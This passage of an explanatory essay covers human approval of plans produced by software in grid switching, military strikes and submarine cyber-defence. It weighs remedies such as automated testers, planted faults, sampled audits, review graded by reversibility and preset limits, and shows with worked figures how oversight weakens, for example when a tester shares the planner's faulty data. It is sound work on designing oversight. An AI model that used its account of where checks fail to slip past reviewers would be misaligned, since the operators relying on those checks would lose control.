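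In RADAR, the fire chief builds the plan, and the software checks it or suggests further steps. The same checks could reject a machine's plan before anyone sees it. Grover and colleagues did their user study with iPass, a similar tool that helps graduate students plan their courses. Automatic checks and suggestions reduced planning time and made users more satisfied. Neither result shows how many bad plans the checks would stop, and choosing courses is much less urgent than fighting a fire.

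Grover and colleagues also warn that the person and the planning software may have different descriptions of the same situation. If the planner and the tester use the same description, any mistakes in it will affect both.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are bad. Thirty break a rule that the tester can check, and 20 depend on a database error that the tester shares with the planner. The tester stops 27 of the 30 rule-breaking plans but none of the other 20. An approver catches 80% of the rule-breaking plans they see and 30% of those that depend on a database error.

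| | Bad plans that reach the approver | Approver's catch rate | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tester | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Tester added, approver checks as before | 23 | 37% | about 15 |
| Tester added, approver stops checking | 23 | 0% | 23 |

Adding the tester reduces the number of bad plans that get through, even though the approver's catch rate falls. The approver is still as good at finding each kind of fault, but nearly all the faults left after testing are the kind that is hard to find. If the approver assumes a tested plan is sound and stops checking, more bad plans get through than before the tester was added.

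Giving the tester its own data, such as current measurements from the power lines instead of the switch positions in the planner's database, can reduce this danger. So can listing what the test did not cover. An operator who reads "Load and timing tested; condition of breakers not tested" knows to phone the crew, while one who sees only a green tick may assume there is nothing left to check.

### Planted faults and sampled reviews

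An organisation can measure how often its approvers catch faults by planting some. Someone takes a sound plan, changes one step to introduce a fault, and puts the plan in the normal queue. If an approver accepts it, the software blocks it and explains the fault. The approver gets feedback that real plans seldom provide, along with an example of a rare fault.

It is better to count a fault as caught only if the approver identifies it, not whenever they reject the plan, because they might reject it for the wrong reason. This also helps with plans from language models, whose output can be partly correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that partly correct output makes over-reliance harder to measure.

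Measuring the catch rate precisely can take months. If approvers catch 30 of 50 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. With 200 planted faults and the same estimate, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. An organisation that plants 20 faults a month would need ten months to reach 200.

Planted faults also change how approvers behave. In the earlier signal-detection example, suppose planted faults raise the share of bad plans from 1% to 2%, and the approver treats them as seriously as real ones. The catch rate rises from 44% to 58%, but false rejections rise from 1.6% to 3.6%. Among 1,000 real plans, the approver catches about one more bad plan and rejects 20 more good ones. Planting faults may still be worthwhile if approvers were paying too little attention before, or if the bad plans are dangerous enough.

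The most serious risk is that somebody carries out a planted plan. Under approval by exception, the block on carrying it out has to work even if the approver never responds. Managers also need to decide what happens to people who miss faults. If they punish every miss, approvers may start rejecting anything unusual.

People can only plant faults that they have thought of. To find others, a separate team can take a random sample of approved plans and check each one thoroughly, using records that the planner doesn't use. At two hours each, reviewing 20 plans a month would take 40 hours. If 2% of approved plans were bad, the team would have about a one-in-three chance of finding any each month, and would find about five in a year. That is slow, but those five could reveal a new kind of fault.

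Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose something similar for submarine crews who monitor cyber-security alerts. The software would log every alert it handled alone so that someone could audit its decisions. It would also occasionally require a person to review a case, to keep the crew in practice. They have not tested the system. Experimenters often give people deliberately wrong advice to measure how they behave, but this does not show whether planting faults year after year keeps approvers alert.

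### Fewer plans, and more time for irreversible ones

If approvers lack time, the simplest remedy is to send them fewer plans. Cyber-security is an extreme example of the problem. Security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and can't deal with 67% of them, according to figures from the security company Vectra AI cited by Conklin and colleagues. The teams report that 83% of alerts are false alarms. Hiring three times as many people might clear the queue, but they would spend most of their time on false alarms.

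Conklin and colleagues would instead give each case one of four levels of review. The software could handle the case alone and keep a record, prompt the operator to check only the riskiest step, request a full review, or send the case to experts on shore. The choice would depend on the risk and the crew's workload, with a higher threshold for interrupting people when they were busy. The software would estimate workload from the submarine's own data, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it had changed course.

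A submarine crew may be busiest when an attack would do the most harm, and this system could hide an alert at that moment. To address this, Conklin and colleagues propose raising the threshold only for low-value alerts, and lowering it whenever the submarine's outside connections make an attack more likely. They acknowledge that handling more cases automatically could encourage the crew to approve the rest without thinking.

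An organisation could also decide how closely to review a plan by whether it can undo the action. Suppose 80 plans arrive in an hour, 60 reversible and 20 irreversible, and 5% of each kind are bad, so on average three reversible plans and one irreversible plan are bad. A bad reversible plan does 5 units of harm and a bad irreversible plan does 200. In that hour, one approver can either spend 45 seconds on every plan and catch 25% of the bad ones, or spend three minutes on each irreversible plan only and catch 60% of the bad ones in that group.

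If the approver spends equal time on every plan, the average loss is 0.75 × (3 × 5 + 200), or about 161 an hour. If the approver spends the same hour reviewing only the irreversible plans, the average loss falls to 3 × 5 + 0.4 × 200, or 95. Google's cooling system works on a similar principle.

An action is reversible only if someone would notice the mistake and undo it before it caused serious harm. An operator can close a breaker again in seconds, but if nobody notices for an hour that a hospital has lost its second supply, the harm may already have happened.

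A series of reversible steps can also lead to a state that is hard to undo. Each of six switching operations might be easy to reverse until the last one overloads a line and disconnects part of the network, so the software would have to grade the whole sequence. This approach is a proposal too, and the figures above show only why it could work.

### Limits set in advance

People can also make their main decision before any plan exists. A grid company could allow software to carry out any switching plan that keeps every line below 90% of its rating, leaves every town with two supplies and finishes within 20 minutes. A commander could forbid strikes on fixed sites whose latest images are more than six months old. Engineers and lawyers could spend weeks on these limits, far longer than anyone would have to review a single plan during a storm or an attack.

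If 900 of 1,000 plans fall within the limits, the approver has ten times as long for each of the remaining 100. But those will tend to be the hard ones, and the approver will have less practice with ordinary plans. A mistake in the limits is also more serious than a mistaken approval, because it can affect all 900 plans.

Militaries already rely on limits set in advance for automated air defences, and these limits can fail. Preset criteria led the Patriot system to misidentify a British Tornado as a missile. The people who wrote those criteria had more time than the crew, but could not foresee that aircraft's flight path.

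Some decisions may be impossible to cover with limits set in advance. Summers argues that there is no fixed rule for deciding whether a lawful strike is also wise, because the answer depends on a changing political situation. For example, peace talks might begin a few days after the limits are written.

A defender of advance limits can reply that the limits don't have to cover every case if the software stops and asks whenever a case is unusual. Stopping to ask works for a strike on a building, which can usually wait. It works less well for an overload expected at six o'clock, so the grid company would also have to agree on a safe fallback, such as briefly cutting power to a factory that had accepted this in its contract. A separate shutdown system can enforce some limits even if the planning software fails.

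The software also has to detect unusual cases. At Minab, a rule against striking schools would not have stopped the attack, because the database listed the school as a military site. The software could have applied a limit on the age of the images despite that error. Good limits probably rely on facts that the software can measure directly, and expire unless somebody renews them.

### Matching remedies to limits

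| What is going wrong | Remedy that fits | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers agree before thinking | Pause, or decide first | Lay people followed less wrong advice, but also rejected more good advice in the meal experiment |
| Checking takes too much effort | Explanations that are easy to check, and displays that show the machine's reasoning | Helped lay people in hard mazes; counter-arguments helped doctors; mixed results for nuclear crews |
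| Plans have too many steps to check | Automated tests | Saved students planning time; catch rate not measured |
| Faults are rare and approvers get no feedback | Planted faults and sampled reviews | Proposed as a routine practice |
| Too many plans arrive | Fewer plans, with review graded by reversibility | Proposed |
| Decisions have to be made in seconds | Limits set in advance | In use in air defence, where they have also failed |

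When a control room has several problems, the order of the remedies matters. Adding a pause when approvers are already overloaded would make the queue longer, so the organisation should reduce the number of plans first. Approvers who lack independent evidence need another source of data, or a tester that has one, because pauses and clearer displays won't provide that evidence. None of the changes in the table would protect an approver whose manager punishes refusals.

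None of these experiments tested a remedy on working professionals under real deadlines. The nuclear crews came closest, because they were licensed operators doing their own job, but in a simulator. The doctors diagnosed invented patients in an online study, and the tests of pauses included only lay people.
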